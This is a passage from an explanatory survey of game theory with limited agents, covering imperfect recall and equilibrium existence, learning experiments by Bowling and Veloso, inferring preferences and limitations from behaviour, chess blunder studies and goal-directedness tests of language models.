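We can check every case by hand in small games like these, but an efficient general test for whether an equilibrium exists is unlikely when players have imperfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding this exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This holds even in two-player zero-sum games where only one player has imperfect recall.

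It is also hard to test for an equilibrium approximately, which means telling games that have one from games in which no set of policies comes close to being one. This problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Roughly, a solver has to find a set of policies and then rule out every possible improvement on it, and each part can be difficult on its own.

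The proofs place a game like the forgetful shoot-out, which has no equilibrium, inside a larger game. One player decides at the start whether to leave or continue, and continuing may lead to the shoot-out. The larger game therefore has an equilibrium only if that player is willing to leave. This depends on how much the opponent could guarantee itself in another part of the game, which is hard to calculate.

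The difficulty remains with milder forms of forgetting. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) studies players who forget only their own past actions, as the shooter does. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for an equilibrium to exist in two-player games of this kind, but also proves that related computations are NP-hard.

Since an equilibrium may not exist, researchers have also studied weaker kinds of stability. One approach treats each decision point as a separate player that takes all the other decisions as given. The shoot-out then has three players: the shooter before the whistle, the shooter at the kick and the goalkeeper. Nash's theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium, and in one equilibrium all three pick either side with equal probability. Neither half of the shooter can improve the score alone, because the other half is equally likely to pick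 either side. But the shooter scores only a quarter of the time, and could score half the time against the same goalkeeper by changing both choices together.

Some players can pass through the same decision point more than once, as the absent-minded driver can. In a *CDT equilibrium*, named after causal decision theory, such a player cannot gain by changing only its present decision, assuming that it follows its policy at every other visit. Nicolas Lambert and colleagues proved in 2019 that every finite game with imperfect recall has such an equilibrium. It may be much worse than the best policy, because an improvement may require the player to change its decisions at several visits together.

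In *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) use the connection with polynomials to search for equilibria. Each player's average payoff is a polynomial in the players' action probabilities, as in Zinkevich's game. They write down conditions that every equilibrium must satisfy, then solve a series of increasingly accurate approximations to the resulting problem. The method either approaches an equilibrium or proves that none exists, and for almost all games it needs only finitely many steps.

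In Zinkevich's game, a pair of policies can satisfy the conditions without being an equilibrium. At ε = 0.1, five pairs satisfy them, meaning roughly that neither player can gain at first by gradually changing its policy. In one pair, the row player always chooses D and the column player always chooses R. The column player then loses 0.10. A small shift towards L raises that loss, but switching completely to L reduces it to 0. In all five pairs, the column player can gain from a large enough change, so the game has no equilibrium.

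Zheng and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the hardness proofs, because the number of steps and the size of each calculation can grow quickly as the game gets larger. They also identify easier classes of games, including *concave* ones, which Rosen's theorem covers. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) uses similar algebra to check whether a game is concave, and applies the check to games with imperfect recall. A designer could use such a check to establish that an equilibrium exists even when none of Bowling and Veloso's theorems applies.

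### Early experiments with limited learners

Bowling and Veloso also tested whether learning programs would find a restricted equilibrium. They used WoLF-PHC, an algorithm that estimates each action's value and gradually shifts probability towards the action with the highest estimate. It takes small steps when its current policy is doing better than the average of its past policies and larger steps when it is doing worse, hence the name "WoLF", short for "Win or Learn Fast". The idea is that a winning player should be cautious, since its opponents are likely to change.

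In Rock-Paper-Scissors, two unrestricted copies of the program settled near an even mix of the three moves, with an average payoff of 0. When one copy had to choose Paper half the time, the unrestricted copy's average payoff rose to 1/6.

The other experiment used a war game called Colonel Blotto. The row player divides four regiments between two battlefields, and the column player divides three. The player who sends more regiments to a battlefield wins 1 plus the number of regiments defeated there, and the other player loses the same amount. In the limited version, the row player controls only two of its regiments, and the other two are placed by chance.

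The table gives the row player's average payoff when both players choose at random which battlefield gets the larger share. Each regiment the limited player doesn't control is assumed to be equally likely to go to either battlefield.

| Row player's choice | Column player sends all three together | Column player splits them 2–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited: all four together | 2 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited: split 3–1 | 0 | 1.5 |
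| Unlimited: split 2–2 | −2 | 2 |
| Limited: two controlled regiments together | 0 | 1.625 |
| Limited: one controlled regiment on each battlefield | −1 | 1.75 |

An unlimited row player should keep all four regiments together 8/9 of the time and split them evenly otherwise. It then earns 14/9, or about 1.56, whatever the column player does. A limited row player can't reliably keep its regiments together. Its best policy is to put the two regiments it controls on the same battlefield, and the column player responds by sending all three of its regiments to one battlefield. Both players then average 0, which raises the unrestricted column player's payoff from −14/9. The learning programs settled on these policies.

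The programs also learned faster in the limited version. Bowling and Veloso's graphs cover 1.2 million rounds for the unlimited game but only 300,000 for the limited one. The researchers suggest that the programs learned faster because they had fewer choices to learn about.

Both experiments used one-state games with convex policy spaces, so a theorem guaranteed that an equilibrium existed. In his thesis, Bowling also tried two tasks that had no such guarantee. He used a new algorithm, GraWoLF, which combines the WoLF principle with a parameterized policy and improves it by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the policy's parameters in the direction that seems to raise the reward.

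One task was the card game Goofspiel. The program described each set of cards by its lowest, lower-quartile, middle, upper-quartile and highest cards. It converted these descriptions into a million yes-or-no features, far fewer than the number of states. Starting with a random policy was not a serious handicap, because random play does better in the worst case than any deterministic policy, which an opponent can beat by always bidding one card higher.

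Since the policies might have no equilibrium to settle on, Bowling couldn't judge the program by whether it settled. Instead, he asked three questions:

- How badly does the learned policy do against a challenger trained to beat it, as in Littman's soccer experiment?
- Is the learned policy better than the random one it started from?
- How much does the players' average payoff swing during learning?

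He trained two copies against each other for 40,000 games and repeated this 30 times. The learned policies lost to their challengers, but by less than the random policy did. They also did better than policies learned with a constant step size, large or small. In the full game with 13 cards per suit, they earned an average of 13.7 against the random policy, with 91 points at stake. The average payoff kept swinging around 0 during learning, and the swings were smaller with WoLF.

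These results show useful learning but not a stable outcome. In the unlimited game, both players have the same position and one's gain is the other's loss, so an equilibrium policy would at least break even against a challenger.

In the other task, Keepout, one robot tried to reach a circle within ten seconds and another tried to stop it. The attacker started a metre from the circle, with the defender halfway between the attacker and the circle. The robots had a tenth of a second of latency, so neither knew exactly where its opponent was or what its opponent had just decided to do. They also used a coarse description of the continuous field. Bowling notes that none of these limitations met the conditions that guarantee an equilibrium.

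In simulation, 4,000 attempts clearly improved the defender. Against the trained defender, the attacker's learned policy did about as well as a random one. Bowling then trained the players for 2,000 attempts in simulation and continued for another 2,000 with real robots on the field. In this single run, both robots improved significantly on their random policies. The attacker learned to change direction suddenly and get past the defender before it could react, and the defender learned to guess when this would happen. Both continued to randomise. In a typical state, the attacker's most likely action had a probability of about 40%, and the defender's about 70%.

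A gradient learner can also fall short of an equilibrium because it makes only small changes, so it can settle on a policy that only a large change would improve. For example, the column player in Zinkevich's game could settle on always choosing R even while the row player always chooses D. Its policy would look stable but would not be a best response. Bowling warns that his method finds only locally optimal policies, so even if the robots had settled, this would not have shown that an equilibrium existed.

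*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 61 test problems in which a single player forgets information. A commercial solver that looks for the best overall policy could handle only tiny problems, so the researchers compared algorithms that look for such local solutions, the CDT equilibria. *Regret matching*, which favours actions that would have done better in the past, was often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent and found policies at least as good. Because each problem has only one player, the results don't show whether several forgetful players would reach a stable outcome together.

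### When a limitation helps the player who has it

In Rock-Paper-Scissors and Colonel Blotto, the limitation hurt the player who had it and helped the opponent. A limitation can't help the limited player in a zero-sum game, because a player's equilibrium payoff equals the most it can guarantee against any opponent. Taking away some of its policies may remove the one with the best guarantee, but can't create a better one.

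Bowling and Veloso's similar claim about team games needs a qualification. Removing policies can't raise the highest reward the team could achieve, but it can stop the team from settling on a poor equilibrium. The two robots in the earlier example earn 1 each only if both press forward, and they can get stuck holding back. If one robot can only press, the other's best response is to press too, so both earn 1, which equals their best outcome without the limitation.

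When players have different interests, a limitation can help one at the other's expense. In Bach or Stravinsky, the first friend was sure of getting 2 when Bach was their only option, because the second friend's best choice was then Bach too. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet called this kind of advantage "the tyranny of the weak".

The gain depends on the second friend finding out about the limitation and being free to respond to it. If the second friend has already bought a ticket for Stravinsky, they will go there anyway, and both friends will get 0. The same happens if the second friend can choose only Stravinsky. Either limitation alone would have helped the friend who had it, but with both, the only restricted equilibrium has the friends attending different concerts.

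## Can an observer tell which limitation an agent has, or whether it has one at all?

Finding out about another player's limitation can be difficult, because different limitations often lead to the same behaviour.

Take the goalkeeper from the penalty shoot-out, which saves 60% of shots on the side it dives to, or 20% of all shots by standing still. Suppose that 70% of kicks go to its left and it never dives. A healthy goalkeeper would always dive left and save 42%. There are at least three possible explanations:

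- Its left dive is broken. Diving right would save only 18%, so standing still is its best choice.
- Its designer gives it a bonus for standing still, worth a quarter of a save. Standing still then earns 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 per kick, more than the 0.42 from diving left.
- Its designer hardwired it to stand still.

An observer can separate these explanations by changing where the kicks go.

| Share of kicks to its right | Left dive broken | Bonus for standing still | Hardwired to stand |
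|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Stands | Dives left | Stands |
| 30% | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| 40% | Dives right | Stands | Stands |
| 80% | Dives right | Dives right | Stands |

A goalkeeper with a broken left dive starts diving right once more than a third of kicks go there, because a right dive then saves more than 20% of kicks. A goalkeeper with the bonus dives to either side once more than three-quarters of kicks go to that side, and a hardwired goalkeeper never dives.

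This test fails if the bonus is 0.4 or more, because then no pattern of kicks makes diving worthwhile. The observer would have to remove the bonus to find out whether the goalkeeper is hardwired. The test also fails if the goalkeeper can't learn that the kicks have changed.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of adjustment to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice goes left or right to look for cheese, which is usually on the right. If experimenters move the cheese to the left and let the mouse learn this over many trials, it should start going left. If they move it for one trial without warning, the mouse will go right as usual, and the experimenters will learn nothing about whether it can adapt.

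Most trained programs stop learning once they are in use, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as part of the agent and generally don't count the finished policy as an agent by itself. To test a goalkeeper whose policy no longer changes, an observer would have to retrain it against different kicks.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

The kick test covers only three explanations and assumes that the goalkeeper otherwise plays as well as it can. Other explanations may fit equally well. Suppose a goalkeeper has two working motors but loses 0.4 for every dive to its left. A left dive then earns at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, no more than standing still. If the goalkeeper stands still when the two options tie, it behaves exactly like the one with the broken left dive, wherever the kicks go.

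Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and limitations. Even an observer who knows what the agent would do in every state knows only the policy

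$$\pi=p(R).$$

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. The table gives three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any behaviour.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows π | 0 for every action |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise |
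| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise |

These pairs make the same predictions but differ in what they imply the agent wants. It may want nothing, to do exactly what it does, or to do anything else.

Researchers already knew that inferring rewards from behaviour, called *inverse reinforcement learning*, could be ambiguous. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove much of the rest. But even this may not help if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

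Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and a reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that explains the policy also produces it, because applying the planner to the reward gives π. The pair's shortest program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
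2. Each pair in the table needs only a few lines of code in addition to π, so it is close to the minimum.
3. A sensible account of what a person wants and where they go wrong needs much more information. For example, it would have to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations. It also doesn't help an observer determine whether an agent wants something or its opposite. Reversing the sign of every reward and giving the agent a planner that reverses it back leaves the behaviour the same and adds very little code.

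The proofs of the second step and the sign reversal assume a programming language in which such operations are short. The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. Even if the conjecture is false, the sign reversal is enough to show that we can't rely on simplicity to work out what the agent wants.

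They also consider several possible fixes. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because a planner that follows π is as fast as π. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out the pairs in the table. But other pairs can divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion, for instance by using one of the table's explanations in half the states and another in the rest.

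A stronger objection is that people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a few simple ones will make inference possible.

An observer might also look inside the agent. In one example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she decides to call. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and be relying on his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. She makes the same call in both cases but reaches it by different steps. Looking inside the agent works only if the observer can tell what each step refers to, which is much harder for a brain than for a program with labelled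 variables.

The result is less discouraging for robot soccer than for human preferences in general. An observer of a match knows that teams want to score, and that a motor failure is a more likely cause of bad play than a reward for losing. Bowling and Veloso's catalogue can serve as a list of such assumptions, since it limits the explanations an observer has to consider.

### Methods that assume something about the agent

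Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. They model temptation by dividing the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1+kd$. With $k=1$, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person prefers $100 now. Thirty days in advance, the $100 is worth about $3.23 and the $110 about $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. A *naive* person doesn't foresee the change of mind, while a *sophisticated* one does and tries to avoid the temptation.

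In one test, a person chose a donut shop on two trips and a vegetarian cafe on one. On the trip to the cafe, they took a long route that avoided passing close to a donut shop. The program compared many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, and gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, even though they had chosen donuts more often.

Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% agreed with the program, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. That is too close to an even split to be good evidence that people reason as the program does. Another experiment gives better evidence. Its 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen earlier trips suggesting that the walker preferred the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for ending up at the donut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for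 the detour. When other participants didn't know what the walker knew or liked, they more often suggested false beliefs or ordinary preferences.

Evans and colleagues had to specify the possible biases in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the bias from behaviour. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough because of the sign reversal, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's rewards in some tasks or that the agent is close to optimal.

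Shah and colleagues simulated 12 agents moving around small grids. Six chose the best action according to their own way of planning, which was either optimal or biased, for example by short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six planned in the same ways but chose actions by the softmax rule, so they made random errors. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. In the version where some rewards were known, 7,000 demonstrations came with their rewards and the method had to infer the rest. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured how much of the highest possible true reward this earned.

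| Method | Average over all 12 agents | Optimal agent | Optimal planning with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal choices | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network trained to assume random errors | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learns the bias, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learns the bias, starting from optimal planning | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learns the bias from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
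| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal choices | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the bias from a random start failed almost completely, as the impossibility result would suggest. On average, learning it with either extra assumption worked better than using either fixed assumption.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the gain from learning the bias is small compared with the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a neural network. This is true of the six agents without random errors, for which the exact calculation averaged 96% and learning from known rewards averaged 87%. For the six with random errors, the exact calculation averaged 48% and learning from known rewards averaged 92%. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the observer's assumption about errors is right.

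*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) assumes instead that an agent plans well but stops early. Suppose someone takes an orange prize over a blue one when both are easy to find, but takes the blue one when the route to the orange is as short as before but harder to work out. A limit on planning can explain this difference, but a model with random errors can't, because the prizes and distances haven't changed.

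The researchers infer this limit together with the agent's rewards. Trying many limits takes little extra computation, because a search that looks 20 moves ahead already includes every shorter search.

In a maze with simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead, the method predicted 44% of actions correctly, compared with 20% for a model with random errors. It also recovered the agents' planning limits almost exactly. This was an easy test, because the agents used the same kind of planner that the method assumes.

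Human chess moves were harder to predict. The method predicted 44.17% of them when it estimated a separate planning limit for each band of player ratings, while a rival method that varied how far players relied on their search instead of their first instincts predicted 43.77%. But the estimated limits varied sensibly, with longer planning for stronger players and for those who had more time or stronger opponents. In a game where one person describes a colour and another has to pick it out, the method was no better than its rivals at identifying the intended colour, but its estimates indicated that only the better players considered how a listener might misunderstand them. Estimating someone's limits can therefore be informative even when it does little to improve predictions.

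### What happens when the assumption is wrong

Suppose an observer doesn't know that the goalkeeper's left dive is broken. When 70% of kicks go to its left, the observer sees it pass up a 42% chance of a save for a 20% chance, and infers that it places a value of at least 0.22 on standing still. If a designer builds that reward into a healthy replacement, the new goalkeeper will also stand still, even though it could dive. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) is about mistakes like this, where the observer is wrong about which options the agent had.

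A mistake about patience can cause a similar error. Suppose an agent takes a reward of 1 now instead of a prize ten steps later. If its discount factor is 0.9, the prize could be worth up to 2.87. An observer who believes the discount factor is 0.99 will conclude that the prize is worth no more than 1.11.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study mathematically how far an agent can differ from the observer's model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines the standard models, including optimal choice and the softmax rule. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that even a slightly wrong model can lead the observer to infer a very wrong reward.

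An observer can learn more from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour if the observer knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can reach for one of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are worth, so the observer learns nothing about which is larger. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and goes for the larger one, so the observer learns which it is.

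### Separating bad aim from bad choices

A darts player may score poorly because they throw inaccurately or because they aim at the wrong place. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (Nieves-Rivera and Archibald, 2024) calls the first a weakness in *execution skill* and the second a weakness in *decision-making skill*. An observer sees where a dart lands but not where the player aimed.

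In the simplified version of darts, suppose that out of 100 darts, 40 land in the 20 and 30 in each of its neighbours, the 1 and the 5. The average score is 9.8. An early method estimated accuracy from the score alone, assuming that the player aimed at the best target. For an average of 9.8, that target would be the 19, and the player would have to miss it about 66% of the time.

The darts all landed in or next to the 20, so the player was evidently aiming there and missed 60% of the time. At that accuracy, the 19 is the better target, so the player is a little more accurate than the score suggests but chooses the wrong target.

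A later method called JEEDS estimates both skills at once. Let σ describe the player's accuracy and λ how reliably the player chooses good targets. The probability that a dart lands at $x$ is

$$P(x\mid\sigma,\lambda)=\sum_t P(t\mid\sigma,\lambda)\,f_\sigma(x\mid t),$$

where $t$ runs over the possible targets. The first factor is the probability of choosing target $t$, given by a softmax rule, and the second is the probability of landing at $x$ after aiming there. Each throw makes some combinations of σ and λ more plausible and others less.

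JEEDS assumes that errors are spread equally in every direction and that skill never changes. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald developed a new method that drops both assumptions. It keeps many guesses about the player's skills, gives more weight to those that fit each new throw, and shifts the guesses slightly to allow for tiredness or improvement. They also applied it to professional baseball pitchers.

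An observer using these methods still needs to know what the player wants. Someone who aims at the 20 because a friend has bet on it would look like a poor decision-maker.

### Measuring mistakes against perfect play

To tell whether an agent has a limitation at all, an observer needs to know what ideal play would be. Ideal play is rarely known in a complex game, but computers have solved every chess position with six or fewer pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used these solutions to find blunders, defined as moves that turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, under perfect play. The data covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs online and 880,000 by top players in tournaments.

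They measured a position's difficulty by the share of legal moves that are blunders, called its *blunder potential* and written β. A simple formula roughly matched the actual blunder rate:

$$\frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}.$$

This is the rate for a player who is $c$ times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The best fit was about $c=15$ for the amateurs and $c=100$ for the top players. With these values, the formula gives blunder rates of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players when half the available moves are blunders, and about 38% and 8% when nine-tenths are.

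Whether a player blundered depended more on the difficulty of the position than on the player's skill. Among amateurs rated from 1200 to 1800, the weakest players blundered less often than the strongest did in positions with a blunder potential 0.2 higher, although a player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200. The researchers also trained a program to predict blunders on a set of amateur decisions, half of which were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

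| Information given to the program | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the position | 75% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| All of these | 75% |

An observer who counts mistakes without allowing for how hard the positions were may learn more about the positions than about the player. When Anderson and colleagues compared decisions made in the same position, predictions from the player's rating alone were correct 62% of the time, and adding the time left raised this to 63%.

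In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, even though they had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up. Players also blundered more often on moves they had thought about for longer, probably because they spend longer on moves they find difficult. An observer who saw only thinking times and blunders might wrongly conclude that thinking longer causes blunders.

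A program of similar strength can be a more useful standard for a limited player than perfect play. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compared chess players with such a program move by move, and found that players who departed from the program's choices sometimes did better than it would have. So a difference from a benchmark is a sign of a limitation only if the benchmark plays better.

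### Do language models use the abilities they have?

An AI system may do a task badly because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these causes. They define *goal-directedness* as

$$\frac{E[R_\pi]-E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}E[R_{\pi'}]-E[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

where $R_\pi$ is the reward the model earns and $R_{\pi_0}$ is the reward from random choices. The set $\Pi_c$ contains the policies within the model's abilities, so it plays the same part as a restricted policy space. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as those abilities allow, even if its result is poor.

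In one task, the model had to choose two blocks out of three, four or five and stack them into the tallest possible tower. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had an error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall a tower it could build if it estimated every block that accurately. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17.5 cm and the model's own towers average 17 cm, the model's score is (17 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.8.

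The eight models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower. Most models were not fully goal-directed, and their ranking was similar across tasks.

Ability and goal-directedness did not always go together. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out the arrangement. On that larger task, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes but still scored very high on goal-directedness.

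Losing track of a long conversation explains only part of why the models did worse on longer tasks. The Gemini models generally did better when led through the small tasks one after another in a single conversation than when they had to organise the whole task themselves. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level that its measuring ability allowed.

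A low score doesn't prove a lack of effort. The models may have learned in training to give short answers or finish quickly, in which case they were pursuing another reward, like the goalkeeper with the bonus. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their score measures only the pursuit of the goal stated in the prompt.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability to succeed. The researchers therefore tested a language model agent's abilities before changing its surroundings. Its behaviour stayed much the same when the changes left the task equally difficult, but was affected by harder tasks and by irrelevant features that looked like goals. They also tested whether they could read information about the goal from the model's internal activity before and after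 it reasoned. This is like looking inside Alice's head, although finding such information doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Signs of each limitation

The table below lists what an observer could expect if one thing changes at a time, assuming that the agent keeps learning and otherwise plays as well as it can. If the agent's policy no longer changes, every limitation may look like hardwired behaviour.

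Some entries differ in only one column. State aliasing and state abstraction look the same until someone improves the sensors. If an agent has instead explored too little, more exploration should change its preferred actions. Extra exploration would be a useful test for pricing programs whose high prices may come from poor exploration instead of collusion.

| Limitation | Different rewards | Different opponent | More practice | Better hardware |
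|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken actuators | Chooses differently among the actions that still work | Same as for different rewards | Learns to work around the fault | The missing action returns |
| Hardwired behaviour | The reflex stays, but the agent may seek or avoid situations that trigger it | The reflex occurs more or less often | Learns when the reflex will occur, but can't suppress it | No change unless someone removes the reflex |
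| Poor control | Aims elsewhere, with the same scatter | Same as for different rewards | Chooses targets that suit its accuracy | Less scatter, and perhaps a new target |
| State aliasing | Behaviour changes in all the merged states together | Same as for different rewards | Finds the best compromise, unless memory can separate the states | A better sensor separates the states |
| Reward shaping | Removing the bonus removes the odd behaviour | Adapts, but still pursues the bonus | Gets better at earning the bonus | The bonus still affects its choices |
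| Exploration at a fixed rate | Prefers different actions, but random ones continue | Same as for different rewards | Random actions continue | Random actions continue |
| State abstraction and options | Merged states change together, and routines still run to the end | Same as for different rewards | Finds the best compromise | A better sensor makes no difference until the designer changes the program |
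| Subproblems | Chooses different ready-made solutions, but doesn't change them | Same as for different rewards | Learns which solution to use when | More computing power helps only if the designer has the agent solve the whole task |
| Parameterized policy | An improvement in one situation may make another worse | Same as for different rewards | Improves, then levels off below the best policy | More memory helps only if the designer adds parameters |

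## Is "physical or rational" the right place to divide limitations?

Dividing limitations into physical and rational sorts them by cause, which does little to help an observer predict how a limited agent will play. State aliasing, a physical limitation, and state abstraction, a rational one, both make an agent act alike in different states. The division also doesn't determine whether equilibria exist. A broken motor (physical) and a fixed exploration rate (rational) both leave the agent free to choose separately in each state, which guarantees an equilibrium when rewards are discounted. The division has problems even as a way of sorting causes.

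### Hard cases

Bowling and Veloso define physical limitations by their source and rational limitations by their purpose. A restriction that a designer imposes for some reason other than learning, such as the emergency stop, fits neither definition cleanly. Bowling and Veloso write that most agents in fast-changing settings need some hardwiring "for fast response and safety", and neither purpose has to do with learning.

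The answer may also depend on where the agent ends and its environment begins. If the agent is only the learning program, an emergency stop is part of the environment, and it makes sense to call it a physical limitation, like a wall. If the agent is the whole robot, the stop is one of its own rules, and calling it physical no longer makes sense. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that even whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on the chosen frame of reference.

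Some of a robot's latency comes from its camera and motors, and some from the program that chooses its actions. If a designer installs a better planner that takes a tenth of a second longer, a ball moving at five metres per second rolls another 50 centimetres before the robot responds. The designer chose that part of the delay, and could remove it with a simpler planner or a faster computer.

With a parameterized policy, a physical limitation can force a rational one. If a complete policy for the card game Goofspiel doesn't fit on the disk, the designer has to compress it. The disk's size is physical, but the designer chooses which distinctions to give up. More storage wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent would still need far too many games to learn the whole policy.

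Sometimes the same behaviour has explanations on both sides of the line. A player that follows the softmax rule may be exploring because its designer told it to, or may be misjudging what each action is worth. Wolpert, in *Information Theory*, adds a third reading. Suppose a player chooses its action probabilities $q$ to maximise

$$E_q[u]+T\,S(q),\qquad S(q)=-\sum_a q(a)\ln q(a),$$

where $u$ is the payoff and the entropy $S(q)$ is highest when the player chooses evenly among its actions. The solution is the softmax rule with temperature $T$. Wolpert interprets the entropy term as a cost of computation, since a player has to work harder to pick out the best action reliably. Limited computation of this kind is in neither half of the catalogue.

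### What the division is still good for

The division does help in deciding what to do about a limitation. That depends on whether anyone can remove it and whether doing so would have drawbacks.

| Limitation | Who could remove it | Likely price |
|---|---|---|
| Broken motor | A mechanic | The repair |
| Emergency stop | The designer | More crashes |
| Latency from a slow planner | The designer | Cruder plans or a faster computer |
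| Exploration | The designer | The agent stops finding out about neglected actions |
| State abstraction | The designer | More states to learn about |
| Parameterized policy | The designer, given enough memory | Much slower learning |

Once a robot has learned to use a repaired motor, it should play at least as well as before. But if its designer removes its state abstraction, it may play worse for a long time, and in a large game it may never catch up.

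The effect on learning speed does not exactly match the division between physical and rational limitations, though. Bowling and Veloso take the faster learning in their limited Colonel Blotto game as evidence for the value of rational limitations, but losing control of half one's regiments is more like a fault than a designer's shortcut. The programs would have learned at the same speed whether a fault or a designer had removed those choices.

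### Judging the result or the reasoning

In 1976, the economist Herbert Simon instead distinguished two kinds of rationality. Behaviour is *substantively rational* if it is "appropriate to the achievement of given goals" under the conditions the actor faces. Only the actor's goals matter, not its abilities, so behaviour that falls short because the actor thinks slowly still fails this standard. Behaviour is *procedurally rational* if it results from appropriate deliberation, even if the result is poor.

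Suppose two goalkeepers each face a kicker who shoots to the goalkeeper's left 70% of the time. One dives left because of a coin toss. The other counts the last ten kicks, finds that by chance six went right, and dives right. The coin-tosser made the better dive despite using a worse method. If the kicker permanently starts favoring the other side, only the counter will adjust. We can therefore use Simon's distinction, but not the physical–rational one, to predict which agents will cope with a change.

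Bowling and Veloso describe their approach as mainly procedural. They take learning methods and their shortcuts as given and work out what behaviour results. But their definition of a restricted best response is less procedural, since it depends only on the payoff and not on how the player found the policy.

Simon also proposed that people *satisfice*, taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies his ideas to AI agents and suggests judging a decision by the information, time and resources available when the agent made it. This standard is fair to the agent, but it doesn't help a designer choose among agents that all meet it.

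### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, offer such a designer a standard. They divide an agent into an *architecture* $M$, the machine, and a *program* $l$ that runs on it. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program is

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf E),$$

where $\mathcal L_M$ contains every program the machine can run and $V$ is the average result over the environments $\mathbf E$ that the agent may face.

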